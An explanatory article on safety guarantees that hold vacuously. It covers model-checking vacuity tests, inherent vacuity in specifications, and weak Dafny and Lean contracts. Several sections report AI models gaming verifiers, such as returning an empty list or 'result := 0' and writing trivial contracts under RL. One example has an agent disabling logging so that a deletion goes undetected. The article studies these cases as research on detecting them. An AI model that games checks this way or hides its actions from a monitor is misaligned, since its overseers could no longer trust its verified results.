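# Safety guarantees that are satisfied vacuously and how to detect them

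## What it means for a guarantee to hold vacuously

A guarantee about a system holds vacuously when it is true but part or all of its content played no role in making it true. The standard example is the requirement that every request eventually receives a grant. A database's lock manager can meet it by eventually granting every lock that a program requests. A system that never receives a request also meets it, even if it has no working way to grant one. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) opens with nearly the same case and points out that an environment that never sends a request makes the requirement true by itself, whatever system is placed in it.

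The term comes from formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check hardware and software. It is used particularly in model checking, which automatically explores the states a design can reach and compares its behaviour with a written requirement. A model checker that finds a violation returns a counterexample, a run in which the requirement fails. When the requirement holds, most of these tools stop and give no further information, as *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* points out, so the user can't tell a vacuous pass from a meaningful one. *Bounded Loops* (2026) applies the term to AI agents, whose work often must pass a gate, an automatic check that decides whether the work counts as finished. A gate that only looks for failing tests will pass a run in which no tests ran.

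### Notation for an agent in an environment

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) gives notation for stating the request example exactly, in a form that suits learning agents. At each step, the environment is in a state s from a set S, the agent takes an action a from a set A, and the environment moves to the next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. A run starts in a state s₀ and ends after H steps, and a reward function scores each step. This setup is called a Markov decision process (MDP), and reinforcement learning methods learn a high-scoring policy from sampled runs.

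Requirements refer to states only through the basic facts that hold there, such as *request* or *grant*. A labelling function L gives the facts that hold at each state, and the trace of a run is the sequence L(s₀), L(s₁), …, L(s_H). A formula is true or false of a trace. The symbols ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if … then") combine facts at a single step, and four temporal operators relate one step to others.

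| Written | Read aloud | True at a given step when |
|---|---|---|
| G p | "always p" | p holds at this step and at every later one |
| F p | "eventually p" | p holds at this step or at some later one |
| X p | "next, p" | there is a next step, and p holds there |
| p U q | "p until q" | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that |

*Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) has examples about an agent that moves among cells, some of which contain bombs. G ¬bomb means "always, no bomb". G ¬bomb ∧ F goal adds that the agent must eventually reach a goal. If the run stops at the goal and the goal is not itself a bomb, the second formula can be written with one temporal operator as ¬bomb U goal, which means "no bomb until the goal".

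The request example can be written as G(request → F grant), which means "always, if there is a request, then eventually a grant". An "if … then" statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. If *request* never appears on a trace, the part in brackets is therefore true at every step, whatever the value of *grant*. This is called antecedent failure, a name that Gurfinkel and Chechik attribute to Beatty and Bryant in 1994. The event that activates a conditional clause, here the request, is its trigger. A witness is a run in which the trigger occurs and the required response follows, so a system with no requests has no witness.

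Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe a vacuous property as one that holds and would still hold if it were made stricter. For example, replacing F grant with false turns the request formula into G(request → false), which is equivalent to G ¬request, meaning that no request ever arrives. The system without requests satisfies even this stricter formula. Model checkers use this kind of substitution to find vacuous passes automatically.

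### Where a guarantee can go empty

A guarantee about an AI system consists of more than a formula. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for building AI systems that come with quantitative proofs of safety, and it names three components of such a guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the model. Most guarantees also depend on assumptions about the environment and on some way of observing what happened. Some measure the system against a reference standard, such as another policy.

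A guarantee can be vacuous because the world model leaves something out. If an engineer models a warehouse without people, every policy satisfies "the robot never strikes a person" in that model, including one that drives at full speed through every doorway. To prevent this, Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too many. But their definition does not require that the system ever enter the situations the specification is about.

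Even with a good model, the trigger may never occur. An assistant that must refer every medical question to a doctor has a perfect record in a deployment where nobody asks one. For learned policies, Bacchiani separates several possible explanations for the same perfect score. The policy may avoid the trigger. The environment may force the required outcome whatever the policy does. Or the ordinary task reward may already produce the same behaviour, so that the clause never shaped training.

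A guarantee can also hold vacuously because the agent has stopped acting. A surgical robot that has switched itself off satisfies a rule against cutting arteries just as fully as one that operates well.

In Bacchiani's model, a formula can refer to the environment only through labels, so evidence of a violation is hidden if the event has no label, and the event cannot make any formula false. Suppose a company forbids an agent to delete customer files and checks the rule by searching the activity log for deletions. If the agent turns off logging before it deletes the files, G ¬deletion is true on the resulting trace even though the agent broke the rule, because the formula covers only deletions that were logged.

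When a guarantee's assumptions are false, the guarantee holds no matter what the system does. Suppose a robot arm has the guarantee "if the operator's signal arrives within one second, the arm stops within two seconds". If a network failure keeps the signal from arriving in time, the arm can move in any way without violating the guarantee. Logically, this is antecedent failure again, but the antecedent is now the assumptions of the whole guarantee instead of a single request.

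A guarantee also holds vacuously if its assumptions contradict one another, because no environment can meet them and any conclusion follows. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports an example from a project that uses AI to translate mathematics into a form a computer can check. One theorem concerned the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. A translation of the formal statement back into ordinary language looked faithful, but a review of the proof found that two of the hypotheses, on the completeness and the ordering of the zeros, could not both be true. The proof compiled, but one could prove any other conclusion from the same hypotheses.

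A guarantee can hold vacuously because its standard excludes nothing. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines a safety envelope as a set of safe states, which an agent respects if no policy it might generate can lead outside the set. If the envelope includes every state, every agent respects it. A bound on regret, the reward an agent lost compared with a stated reference policy, can also hold vacuously when the reference policy can achieve nothing.

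### Safety, liveness and the system that does nothing

A system can pass most safety requirements by stopping, because they only require that certain things not happen. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the properties one might prove about a program into safety properties, which are claims that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which are claims that something must happen. One of his examples of safety is partial correctness, which means that a program that starts with correct input cannot terminate without producing the correct output. A program that loops forever is partially correct because it never terminates, but it lacks the liveness property of termination.

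*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally distinguishes safety from liveness. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as the set P of runs it allows. A program has the property if all its runs belong to P.

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can bring it back into P. The violation happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing later can repair it.
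- P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch has some continuation that lands in P. However badly a run has gone so far, the good thing remains possible.

"Defining Liveness" proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "no bomb until the goal" divides into "no bomb before the goal" and "the goal eventually". The paper also shows that the only property in both classes is the one that allows every run.

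A safety property is violated only when a bad event occurs, and a system that takes no steps seldom produces one. Lamport's worked example in 1977 was a buffer that holds at most b messages, with one process adding messages and another removing them. The number of messages n must always satisfy 0 ≤ n ≤ b. The buffer starts empty, so if neither process ever moves, n stays at 0 and the requirement holds. In later teaching material, *Session 9 Liveness*, Lamport says the same of mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes must never be in a critical section of their code at once. An algorithm in which no process ever enters that section satisfies the rule trivially. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) generalizes the point to AI agents that act through software tools. For any safety property that allows at least one run, if the history so far is acceptable, blocking the agent's next action never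 creates a violation.

The result in *What Can Be Enforced?* evaluates a history by the effects of the agent's actions, and a blocked action adds no effect. But doing nothing can violate a guarantee when time passes or the surroundings change on their own. Lamport notes in the same teaching material that a deadline is a safety property, because a finite part of the run is enough to show that the time has passed. Similarly, a car whose controller freezes on a downhill road will violate "never hit the barrier" by rolling into it.

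The natural remedy is to add a liveness requirement. An agent that stays in its first cell satisfies G ¬bomb but fails F goal. However, many liveness requirements are conditional, so they are also open to antecedent failure. Alpern and Schneider consider "leads-to" properties, in which any event of one type must eventually bring an event of another, and observe that such a property holds on a run where neither event happens. The requirement about requests and grants is a leads-to property. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* gives two requirements for AI agents, which are never to hold two conflicting commitments at once (safety) and to eventually respond to every high-priority request (liveness). An agent meets both if it commits to nothing and its inbox marks nothing as high priority.

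The definition from model checking also misses the problem with the motionless agent. G ¬bomb has no idle part, because the only stricter version that substitution can produce is G false, which fails on every trace. The test that detected the problem with the request formula therefore finds nothing wrong here. The guarantee is still empty in a wider sense, because the agent satisfied it through inactivity rather than skill at avoiding bombs. Detecting this requires looking outside the formula and comparing the agent with a do-nothing policy. If a policy that takes no effective action would also pass, the pass is no evidence that the agent can work safely. The comparison matters for any objective that rewards restraint, such as an impact penalty, which penalizes an agent for changing the world relative to a baseline.

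"Safety" has a looser sense in AI. Dalrymple and colleagues say in a footnote that they use it for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, whichever of Lamport's classes those fall into. A safety specification in their sense can therefore include liveness requirements, and it needs some to rule out the idle system.

### Vacuity, error and harm

A vacuous guarantee is true, and its proof can be flawless. An unsound proof is different because the checker has accepted a conclusion that does not follow. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), which examines programs that language models write together with their proofs, distinguishes the two. Dafny, the verifier in its experiments, does prove the obligations that the actual program and its assumptions generate. If those obligations require very little, a more reliable verifier would accept them too.

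A vacuous guarantee also differs from a false one, where the property fails in the real world, often because the world model was wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for model error. If the model errs with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy with a proof over those n steps will satisfy the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is about 37%. The bound does not measure vacuity, because even in a perfectly accurate model (ε = 0), a robot can meet its specification by never leaving the charging dock. A guarantee can also be both vacuous and false. In the warehouse model without people, "never strikes a person" holds vacuously, but it may well be false on the real warehouse floor.

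A vacuous pass is not always a defect. Suppose a robot must wash its wheels after any visit to a chemical store, and it learns a route that avoids the store. The washing rule holds only because its trigger never occurs, and the site manager is probably happy with that. But even a thousand such runs give the manager no evidence about whether the robot would wash its wheels if a blocked corridor forced it through the store. Bacchiani deliberately does not rank the possible explanations of a clause's role from good to bad, because the same inactivity can be a sensible choice or a gap in the assurance, depending on whether anyone will later rely on the response.

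Practitioners report different experiences of how often vacuous passes signal a real fault. Researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa, whom Gurfinkel and Chechik quote, wrote that in new hardware designs vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015), in *Vacuity in practice*, cite studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuity as a problem. They propose a narrower notion, temporal antecedent failure, which in their own experience always did indicate a problem. The difference may depend partly on the trigger. A hardware designer who writes a rule about requests expects requests to arrive, so their absence from the model is almost certainly a mistake, whereas someone who writes a rule about chemical spills may hope it never applies.

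## How model checkers find vacuous passes

A model checker works on a finite model of a design. The model has labelled states and arrows from each state to the states that can come next. Every state has at least one arrow out of it, so runs go on forever.

When the tool finds a violation, an engineer can replay the counterexample to see which step went wrong, but a pass comes with nothing to replay. In 1997, Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, reported how often such passes were vacuous. Gurfinkel and Chechik quote the group as writing that "typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously" in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. The figure reflects one laboratory's experience and covers only first runs, when the design, the specifications and the model of the environment are all new. A single mistake in the environment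 model that keeps the request line low forever makes every formula about requests pass.

### The mutation test

Beer and colleagues call a formula that a design satisfies vacuous in one of its parts if the design would still pass with any other formula in that part's place. Nobody can try every replacement, but when the part appears only once, testing a single replacement is enough. The test has five steps.

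1. Choose a part of a formula that has passed.
2. Count the negations that apply to the part. An even number, including zero, gives it positive polarity and an odd number gives it negative polarity. "If p then q" means the same as ¬p ∨ q ("not p, or q"), so p counts as sitting under a negation.
3. Replace a positive part with *false* or a negative part with *true*. The result is the strengthening mutant, a copy of the formula that is at least as hard to satisfy as the original.
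4. Run the model checker on the mutant.
5. If the mutant holds, report that the original formula passed vacuously in that part. If it fails, keep the counterexample and go on to the next part.

The third step works because *false* is the strongest possible claim and *true* is the weakest. Putting a stronger claim in a positive position makes the whole formula harder to satisfy, and so does putting a weaker claim in a negative position. A design that passes with the hardest replacement would therefore pass with any other.

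In the request formula G(request → F grant), F grant is not negated, so the test replaces it with *false* and gets G ¬request, as before. The implication negates *request*, so the test replaces it with *true* and gets G F grant, which means that grants keep coming forever.

One lock manager never receives a request and never grants anything. A second grants every request and makes no other grants, and its environment may stop sending requests at any time. A third grants the lock at every second step, whatever requests arrive.

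| Lock manager | G(request → F grant) | Mutant G ¬request | Mutant G F grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requests | holds | holds | fails |
| Grants on request | holds | fails | fails |
| Fixed timetable | holds | fails | holds |

All three lock managers satisfy the original formula. The first also satisfies the mutant G ¬request, which is antecedent failure. The third also satisfies G F grant, so the condition about requests does not affect the result, even though requests do arrive. Only the second lock manager's pass depends on every part of the formula.

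Kupferman and Vardi extended the method to test every part of a formula. In the request formula, those parts include both *grant* and F grant, but replacing either with *false* produces G ¬request. If a larger part of a formula doesn't affect the result, nothing inside it does either. A tool that only needs to know whether a pass is vacuous can therefore test just the innermost parts, which takes one extra model-checking run for each place where a basic fact appears.

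### What a failed mutant gives the engineer

When a mutant fails, the model checker prints a counterexample, which is also a witness that the original formula passes non-vacuously. On the second lock manager, the counterexample to G ¬request is a run in which a request arrives. The original formula holds on every run, so a grant must follow that request. Sometimes the tool prints only the steps up to the request, because those are enough to refute G ¬request. The engineer can then extend the run in any way the model allows until the grant appears.

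A witness lets an engineer inspect a pass as closely as a failure. They might see that the grant arrived 400 cycles after the request, which "eventually" permits but nobody wanted. However, one witness does not show that the grant depended on the request. The timetable lock manager also produces a run in which a request arrives and a grant follows, and only the second mutant shows that the grant would have come without the request.

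For this reason, each part of the formula needs its own counterexample. For *request* in the second lock manager, the counterexample to G F grant is a run in which requests and grants both eventually stop. Together with the first witness, it indicates that the lock manager responds to requests and stays idle without them. This reasoning depends on the tool searching every run, which is rarely possible for a learned policy.

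### Parts that appear more than once

Replacing one occurrence at a time with a constant can miss a vacuity when the same part of a formula appears in several places. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* (Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues) gives the example (¬busy ∧ ack) ∨ (busy ∧ ack), which is equivalent to *ack*, so *busy* is irrelevant. Suppose an engineer requires this formula at every step, and the design always acknowledges but is sometimes busy and sometimes not. Replacing the first *busy*, which is negative, with *true* leaves only busy ∧ ack, which fails whenever the design is not busy. Replacing the second, which is positive, with *false* leaves only ¬busy ∧ ack, which fails whenever the design is busy. Because both mutants fail, the test misses the vacuity.

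In 2003 Armoni and colleagues proposed replacing every occurrence of the part with the same new fact x, whose value can change freely from step to step. Under their definition, called trace vacuity, the original formula is vacuous in the part if the design satisfies the resulting formula for every possible history of x. In the example, the resulting formula is (¬x ∧ ack) ∨ (x ∧ ack), which holds for every x because one side or the other always reduces to *ack*.

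Trace vacuity also prevents unrelated parts of a model from changing the verdict, which can happen under the older definition. Gurfinkel and Chechik illustrate the problem with the requirement that if p is true now, it will be true at the next step. Suppose a model has a single state, in which p is true. Any formula about this model has the same value at every step, so the requirement still holds whatever formula replaces p, and the older definition counts the pass as vacuous. If an engineer then adds an unrelated bit that flips at every step, replacing p with the bit gives "if the bit is on now, it will be on at the next step", which is false. The pass is therefore no longer vacuous, although nothing about p has changed. Under trace vacuity, x can flip at every step even if nothing in the model does, so the verdict is the same with or without the bit.

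But replacing all occurrences of a subformula together can miss problems that the simpler test catches. In grant ∨ (up U grant), the first *grant* is redundant, because "up until grant" is already true if the grant comes now. The simpler test finds this by replacing only that occurrence with *false*. Replacing both occurrences together misses it, because the second one matters. Fisman and colleagues conclude that each approach catches problems the other misses, so a thorough check would use both.

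For branching-time logics, such as CTL and the more general CTL*, the test can give different verdicts on designs that behave identically. Formulas in these logics can distinguish what happens on every possible future from what happens on some possible future. Consider the claim "either p holds in every possible next state, or p fails in every possible next state". If the initial state has only one successor, the claim still holds when any proposition x replaces p, because x must be either true or false in that successor. The test therefore counts p as irrelevant. If an engineer splits the successor into two identical copies, the design behaves exactly as before, but x can now be true in one copy and false in the other. The claim with x then fails, so the test counts p as relevant.

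Gurfinkel and Chechik propose bisimulation vacuity as a remedy. Two models are bisimilar if each can match the other's steps, state by state, so they satisfy the same CTL* formulas. Bisimulation vacuity lets x vary over every model bisimilar to the original, so it gives the same verdict, that p matters, for the version with one successor and the version with two copies.

The added stability can require much more computation. The trace test for LTL, the logic used in the examples about requests, is in the same complexity class as ordinary model checking. Detecting bisimulation vacuity is EXPTIME-complete for CTL, so the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. For CTL* it is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the growth is doubly exponential. But if a formula makes claims only about all possible futures, as most safety requirements do, Gurfinkel and Chechik can reduce the detection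 of vacuous passes to model checking. The definitions also agree about any part that appears only once, so for a formula like the one about requests, the fastest test gives an engineer the same answer as the others.

### Vacuities that engineers ignore

Mutation reports every part that plays no role, even when the designer intended that. For example, the designer of the timetable lock manager may have chosen the timetable because it is simple and no program can starve. A warning that the requests are irrelevant to the grants would then be correct, but the designer would already know it.

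Ben-David and colleagues object that some definitions have this problem and also come with slow algorithms, so a user can wait a long time for uninteresting results. Their objection carries some weight because Ben-David was one of the four IBM researchers who had reported the 20% figure. Their narrower notion, temporal antecedent failure, extends the original idea of a trigger that never occurs to triggers that unfold over several steps.

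Triggers of this kind are common in industrial work. Recent industrial languages for writing hardware properties include regular expressions, which describe patterns of events over successive steps. *Regular vacuity* notes that earlier methods for detecting vacuity covered only temporal logics without regular expressions. Suppose a rule says that the controller must reset after a request, followed by one or more busy steps, and then an error. Each of these events may occur in the design, but if they never occur in that order, the rule never applies.

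To check such a rule, a model checker first builds an automaton, a small machine that reads a run step by step and tracks how much of the pattern has appeared. One state means "request seen", another "request and busy steps seen", and a third "error seen, reset due". The tool then explores the design and the automaton together. If the automaton never reaches the third state, no run completes the trigger. Ben-David and colleagues detect vacuity from the automaton for the original property, so they do not need a separate check for each mutant. In their experiments, this added negligible run time. They also compute the reasons for a vacuity, again with negligible overhead. In the reset example, it would help the engineer to know that the design reaches the busy steps but that no error can follow them.

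However, the narrower notion misses some real faults. If a wiring mistake holds the grant line permanently on, requests still arrive, so there is no antecedent failure, and every request is granted. The mutant G F grant also holds, and a warning about this would alert the engineer to the fault. But the same mutant holds for the timetable lock manager, where nothing is wrong, so a tool that suppresses the unwanted warning for the lock manager also suppresses the useful one for the wiring mistake.

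According to *Timed vacuity*, most industrial model checkers now include some form of vacuity detection. The paper extends detection to real-time systems, focusing on whether the time limits in a specification affect whether it is satisfied.

### Specifications that are vacuous in every system

The tests so far need a design to check, but engineers often write the specification first, and a synthesis tool can build a system directly from it. Before a design exists, engineers can check whether any system could satisfy the whole specification non-vacuously.

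*Vacuous Real-time Requirements* (Post, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2011) gives an example with two rules for a car's assistance function. The first says that if the driver presses a button for more than 5 seconds, the function must not stay off for more than 10 seconds. The second says that the button is never pressed for more than 3 seconds. The rules are consistent, but in every system that satisfies both, the button is released too early for the first rule to apply. One repair Post and colleagues suggest is to limit the second rule to the period before startup, so that a long press can occur afterwards.

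Their method finds such conflicts without needing a system design. It turns each rule into an automaton with clocks, whose states record how much of the forbidden behaviour has happened. For the first rule, the forbidden behaviour is a press of more than 5 seconds with the function off, followed by more than 10 further seconds with it still off. The method runs all the automata in parallel and looks for a reachable state in which each forbidden pattern has progressed as far as it can without breaking its rule. The second rule ends every press at 3 seconds, so the first rule's clock never reaches 5. The last phase of the first rule's pattern therefore never begins, which makes the rule vacuous.

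Post and colleagues applied the method to more than 200 requirements from ten components in Bosch's automotive projects. Eight components had no vacuities, one had a single vacuity, and the tenth was too complex for their implementation. The IBM figure of 20%, which would imply about forty vacuous requirements in a set of that size, measures something different. The IBM group counted vacuous passes on a particular design in a particular environment, while Post and colleagues looked only for requirements that are vacuous in every system. They also think that manual reviews resolve most vacuities while engineers are still collecting requirements, which would leave fewer for an automatic check to find.

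Fisman and colleagues call this inherent vacuity and define it in two ways for LTL. A specification is inherently vacuous under the first definition if it is equivalent to one of its strengthening mutants, and under the second if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. The second definition looks looser, because the part of the specification that doesn't affect the result might differ from one system to another.

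They prove that the two definitions coincide. Suppose no single part is idle in every system that satisfies the specification. Then each part matters in at least one satisfying system, and these systems can be combined into one large system that can start in any of them. The large system satisfies the specification, and every part matters somewhere in it, so it does not satisfy the specification vacuously. So if all satisfying systems are vacuous, at least one part must be idle in all of them. The argument works only if systems can run in more than one way. In a system with a single run that satisfies p ∨ q, one half is always idle because one true half is enough, but which half is idle depends on the system.

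To test a part, a tool searches for a run that satisfies the specification but violates the mutant. If there is none, the two are equivalent and the part has no effect in any design. This search is an LTL satisfiability problem, which asks whether any run makes a formula true, and the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the formula. Engineers who write specifications before designs already check satisfiability to rule out contradictions, and testing a part is no harder in principle.

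Large specifications can become inherently vacuous without anyone making an obvious mistake. In an example from Fisman and colleagues, one engineer writes that in mode 1 an event must eventually happen, and another writes the same for mode 2. A third formula says that the system is always in one of the two modes. Together, the formulas require the event to keep happening forever, whatever the mode, although neither engineer may have noticed.

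Other cases come from mistakes in the logic of the formula. A beginner who wants to say that an error signal stays on forever once it comes on might write G(error → (error U error)). This formula is true of every run, because error U error holds whenever error does. The intended formula is G(error → G error).

A formula can also be redundant because the others already imply it. Fisman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 9 of a set of 17 formulas from a real hardware block's specification were redundant. Redundant formulas don't harm the design, but they make 17 passes on that set much weaker evidence than they appear.

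An engineer who finds a vacuity may have good reason not to simplify the specification. In the example with two modes, they may want to keep separate formulas because they expect to refine each mode later or add a third. A synthesis tool, by contrast, can produce a smaller system in less time from the simpler version. Sometimes the specification should require more. Suppose a rule says that every request must eventually receive a grant of type 1 or type 2. A mutant that drops type 2 is stronger, and a system can still satisfy it. Fisman and colleagues point out that the engineer may not want to drop either type, and may realize from the result that the rule should have required both grants.

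Synthesis also changes which formulas count as equivalent, because the environment controls some of the signals. A system cannot guarantee a formula that restricts what its environment sends, so a satisfiable formula may still be impossible to implement. For general LTL specifications, checking inherent vacuity in this setting takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as does checking whether any system can meet the specification. If a specification passes the vacuity check, some system satisfies it non-vacuously, but a synthesizer may still choose one that satisfies it vacuously.

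GR(1) is a part of LTL that allows much more efficient synthesis. Its specifications separate assumptions about the environment from guarantees by the system. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, define several types of vacuity for both the elements of a specification and the individual values its variables can take. Like Fisman and colleagues, they detect vacuity with LTL satisfiability checks. They also define a vacuity core, which helps to locate the cause. In the car example, the second rule makes the first vacuous, which would be much harder to see if there were two hundred requirements instead of two.

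Maoz and Shalom found that vacuities were common in benchmarks from the literature and that their tool could detect them efficiently. Removing the vacuous elements could also significantly reduce synthesis time.

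## Verified programs and proofs with empty specifications

Model checkers mostly examine systems that run indefinitely, but many programs take an input, return an output and stop. Programmers usually specify these programs with contracts. A precondition is what must be true of the input, and a postcondition is what must then be true of the output. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, preconditions follow the keyword `requires` and postconditions follow `ensures`. The verifier turns the program and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. If the solver proves them all, every run that starts from an input that satisfies the precondition ends with an output that satisfies the postcondition.

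*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) treats a contract as the set of behaviours it permits, which are the input-output pairs (x, y) for which Pre(x) → Post(x, y) is true. Verification proves that the contract permits everything the program does, but not that it excludes anything else. A contract with the postcondition *true* permits every pair, so it doesn't constrain the output. A contract with the precondition *false* also permits every pair, because no input satisfies the precondition. This is antecedent failure again, and two preconditions that contradict each other cause it even if nobody writes *false*.

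Both problems also occur in Lean, a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer checks step by step. A program's specification in Lean is a theorem, with hypotheses about the inputs and a conclusion about the output. If the conclusion is trivial, proving the theorem establishes almost nothing about the program. If the hypotheses contradict one another, as in the theorem about Fresnel integrals, the proof gives no evidence that the conclusion is true.

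A method's weak contract can also prevent Dafny from verifying code that calls the method, because Dafny checks the caller against the contract and ignores the method's code. Huang and colleagues give the example of a method that returns the largest element of an array, with a contract that only requires the result to be at least as large as every element. Even if the method's code is correct, Dafny cannot verify a caller that relies on the result being an element of the array.

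### A sorting task that the empty list passes

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. In vericoding, a language model receives a formal specification and must write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. One Lean task, LC0033, calls for a function that sorts a list of integers and removes duplicates. Given [5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123], it should return [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123]. The specification requires the result to be in ascending order and also requires, for every integer x:

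x ∈ result ↔ (x ∈ input ∧ x occurs exactly once in result)

The symbol ∈ means "is in" and ↔ means "if and only if". A language model answered with a function that always returns the empty list, and Lean accepted the proof. For every x, the left side is false because nothing is in the empty list, and the right side is false because every integer occurs zero times in it. An "if and only if" statement is true when both sides are false, so the condition holds for every x. The empty list also counts as sorted.

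The specification wrongly puts the condition about occurring once inside the "if and only if", which allows the function to leave out any value. It therefore requires only that each element of the result comes from the input and appears once. For the nine-number list above, 64 outputs pass, one for each subset of its six distinct values, and only one of them is the intended answer. A corrected specification would require "x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ input" for every x, and state separately that no value occurs twice in the result. Returning the empty list would then fail for every nonempty input. The task file includes the nine-number example with its correct answer, but only as a comment, which Lean ignores.

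To prevent cheating, Bursuc and colleagues used scripts that rejected answers containing `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or `assume false`, which makes everything after it provable in Dafny. The scripts also stopped models from altering the specification. The empty-list answer required none of these tricks, because the specification as written allowed it.

The benchmark contains other weak specifications besides LC0033. Another Lean task is to compute the convolution of two lists, which combines them by multiplying and adding their elements. The theorem requires only that the output have the right length, so a list of zeros of that length would pass. In a third task, a language model translating a specification from Dafny to Verus replaced a detailed check of the input's validity with the constant *true*. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successes for each language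 and data source. They judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated. The sample was small, so these figures are rough estimates for the whole benchmark.

### Proofs with no postcondition

A verifier can accept a program whose specification contains no postcondition. *Verified but Vacuous* measured how often this happens in a pipeline that Li and colleagues published in 2025. In the pipeline, a language model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler converts it to Python. The study reproduced the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on each of the 164 short programming tasks in the HumanEval benchmark. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 samples, or 99.1%.

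The researchers then applied a specification-binding test to the accepted samples. The test reads the program without running it and looks for a postcondition that names a predicate or function defined in a separate specification file. Only 1.9% of the accepted samples had one. Another 3.4% had a postcondition that named nothing from such a file, and 94.7% had no postcondition. On two other sets of Python tasks, 2.7% and 2.3% of accepted samples passed the test.

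A likely cause is the example in the pipeline's prompt, although the experiment did not isolate its effect. The example has no postcondition, and its main method contains `expect` statements giving the right answers for particular inputs. Dafny assumes these statements during verification and checks them only when the program runs. For most samples, therefore, Dafny had proved only basic facts, such as that the program terminates and that each of its operations is well defined. The programs mostly worked, and 92.6% of all the HumanEval samples passed the benchmark's basic tests. The proofs added very little to the evidence from those tests.

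*Verified but Vacuous* cautions that a specification can fail the binding test without being vacuous. For a function that doubles a number, `ensures r == 2 * x` fully specifies the result, but it fails the test because it uses no outside predicate. Conversely, a postcondition passes if it uses an outside predicate that is always true. The 1.9% therefore does not measure how many proofs were meaningful. The 94.7% with no postcondition is better evidence of emptiness, since those samples contained no general claim about the output.

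The same researchers' pipeline, VCG, rejects any component that fails the binding test. They used it to produce Rust programs and ran the fully verified ones on hidden tests. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.5%), and on part of another, VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8%). Weak predicates could explain such failures. In the paper's example, a predicate named `MaxCorrect` accepts any number that isn't negative, so a program that returns 0 as the maximum of [5, 3, 7] passes both Dafny and the binding test. Faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also cause failures, and the researchers did not determine how much each cause contributed.

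### Training on the verifier's verdict

Weak specifications matter more when a developer uses the verifier's results to train a model. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 618 Dafny tasks. For each task the model wrote eight programs, and training made it more likely to produce the ones that scored best. A program scored 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. It also scored 0 if the model had changed the contract or switched off verification.

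The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581. Because the scoring rule gives partial credit, this peak implies that between about 53% and 58% of the programs verified. Tan examined the logged outputs for five of these tasks to find out how the model had earned its rewards. One task, about packing cowbells into boxes, had `result >= 0` as its only postcondition, and the model's program was `result := 0`.

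In another task, the model had to compute part of a farm's area. The specification defined a helper function with the complete formula, and the postcondition required the result to equal the helper's value. The model called the helper. Tan counts both cases as specification hacking, but only the cowbell proof is vacuous. The farm specification determines the answer exactly, and the program returns it. However, passing the farm task is weak evidence that the model can write an algorithm.

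Tan then had another language model rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark for difficulty, faithfulness to the intended task and how much of the solution they revealed. Filtering on these ratings left 1,149 tasks. In a new training run on the filtered set, the held-out reward reached 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. Tan interprets the lower scores as a more honest signal. The scores are consistent with that interpretation, but the filter also removed easy tasks, which could also have lowered them. The diagnosis was based on five tasks, too few to determine how much of the original gain came from weak specifications.

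In Tan's experiment the contracts were fixed, so the model could only exploit weaknesses already in them. A model that writes its own contract can introduce new ones. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write specifications for finished Dafny code. When the reward depended only on whether the result compiled and verified, the verification rate improved significantly, but the quality of the specifications kept falling. The model learned to leave out clauses that were hard to verify and to write trivial ones.

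To counter this, Yan and colleagues added a reward for contracts at least as strong as a reference contract. The verifier must prove two implications, in which *ref* marks the reference and *new* marks the model's version:

- Pre_ref → Pre_new, so the new contract covers every input that the reference covers.
- Pre_ref → (Post_new → Post_ref), so on those inputs the new postcondition promises at least as much.

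The precondition *false* fails the first check if the reference allows any input, and the postcondition *true* fails the second unless the reference is itself trivial. With the extra reward, quality stopped falling, but the verification rate was slightly lower. The method depends on the reference, however, and another language model wrote the references in Yan and colleagues' data.

### Outputs that a specification should reject

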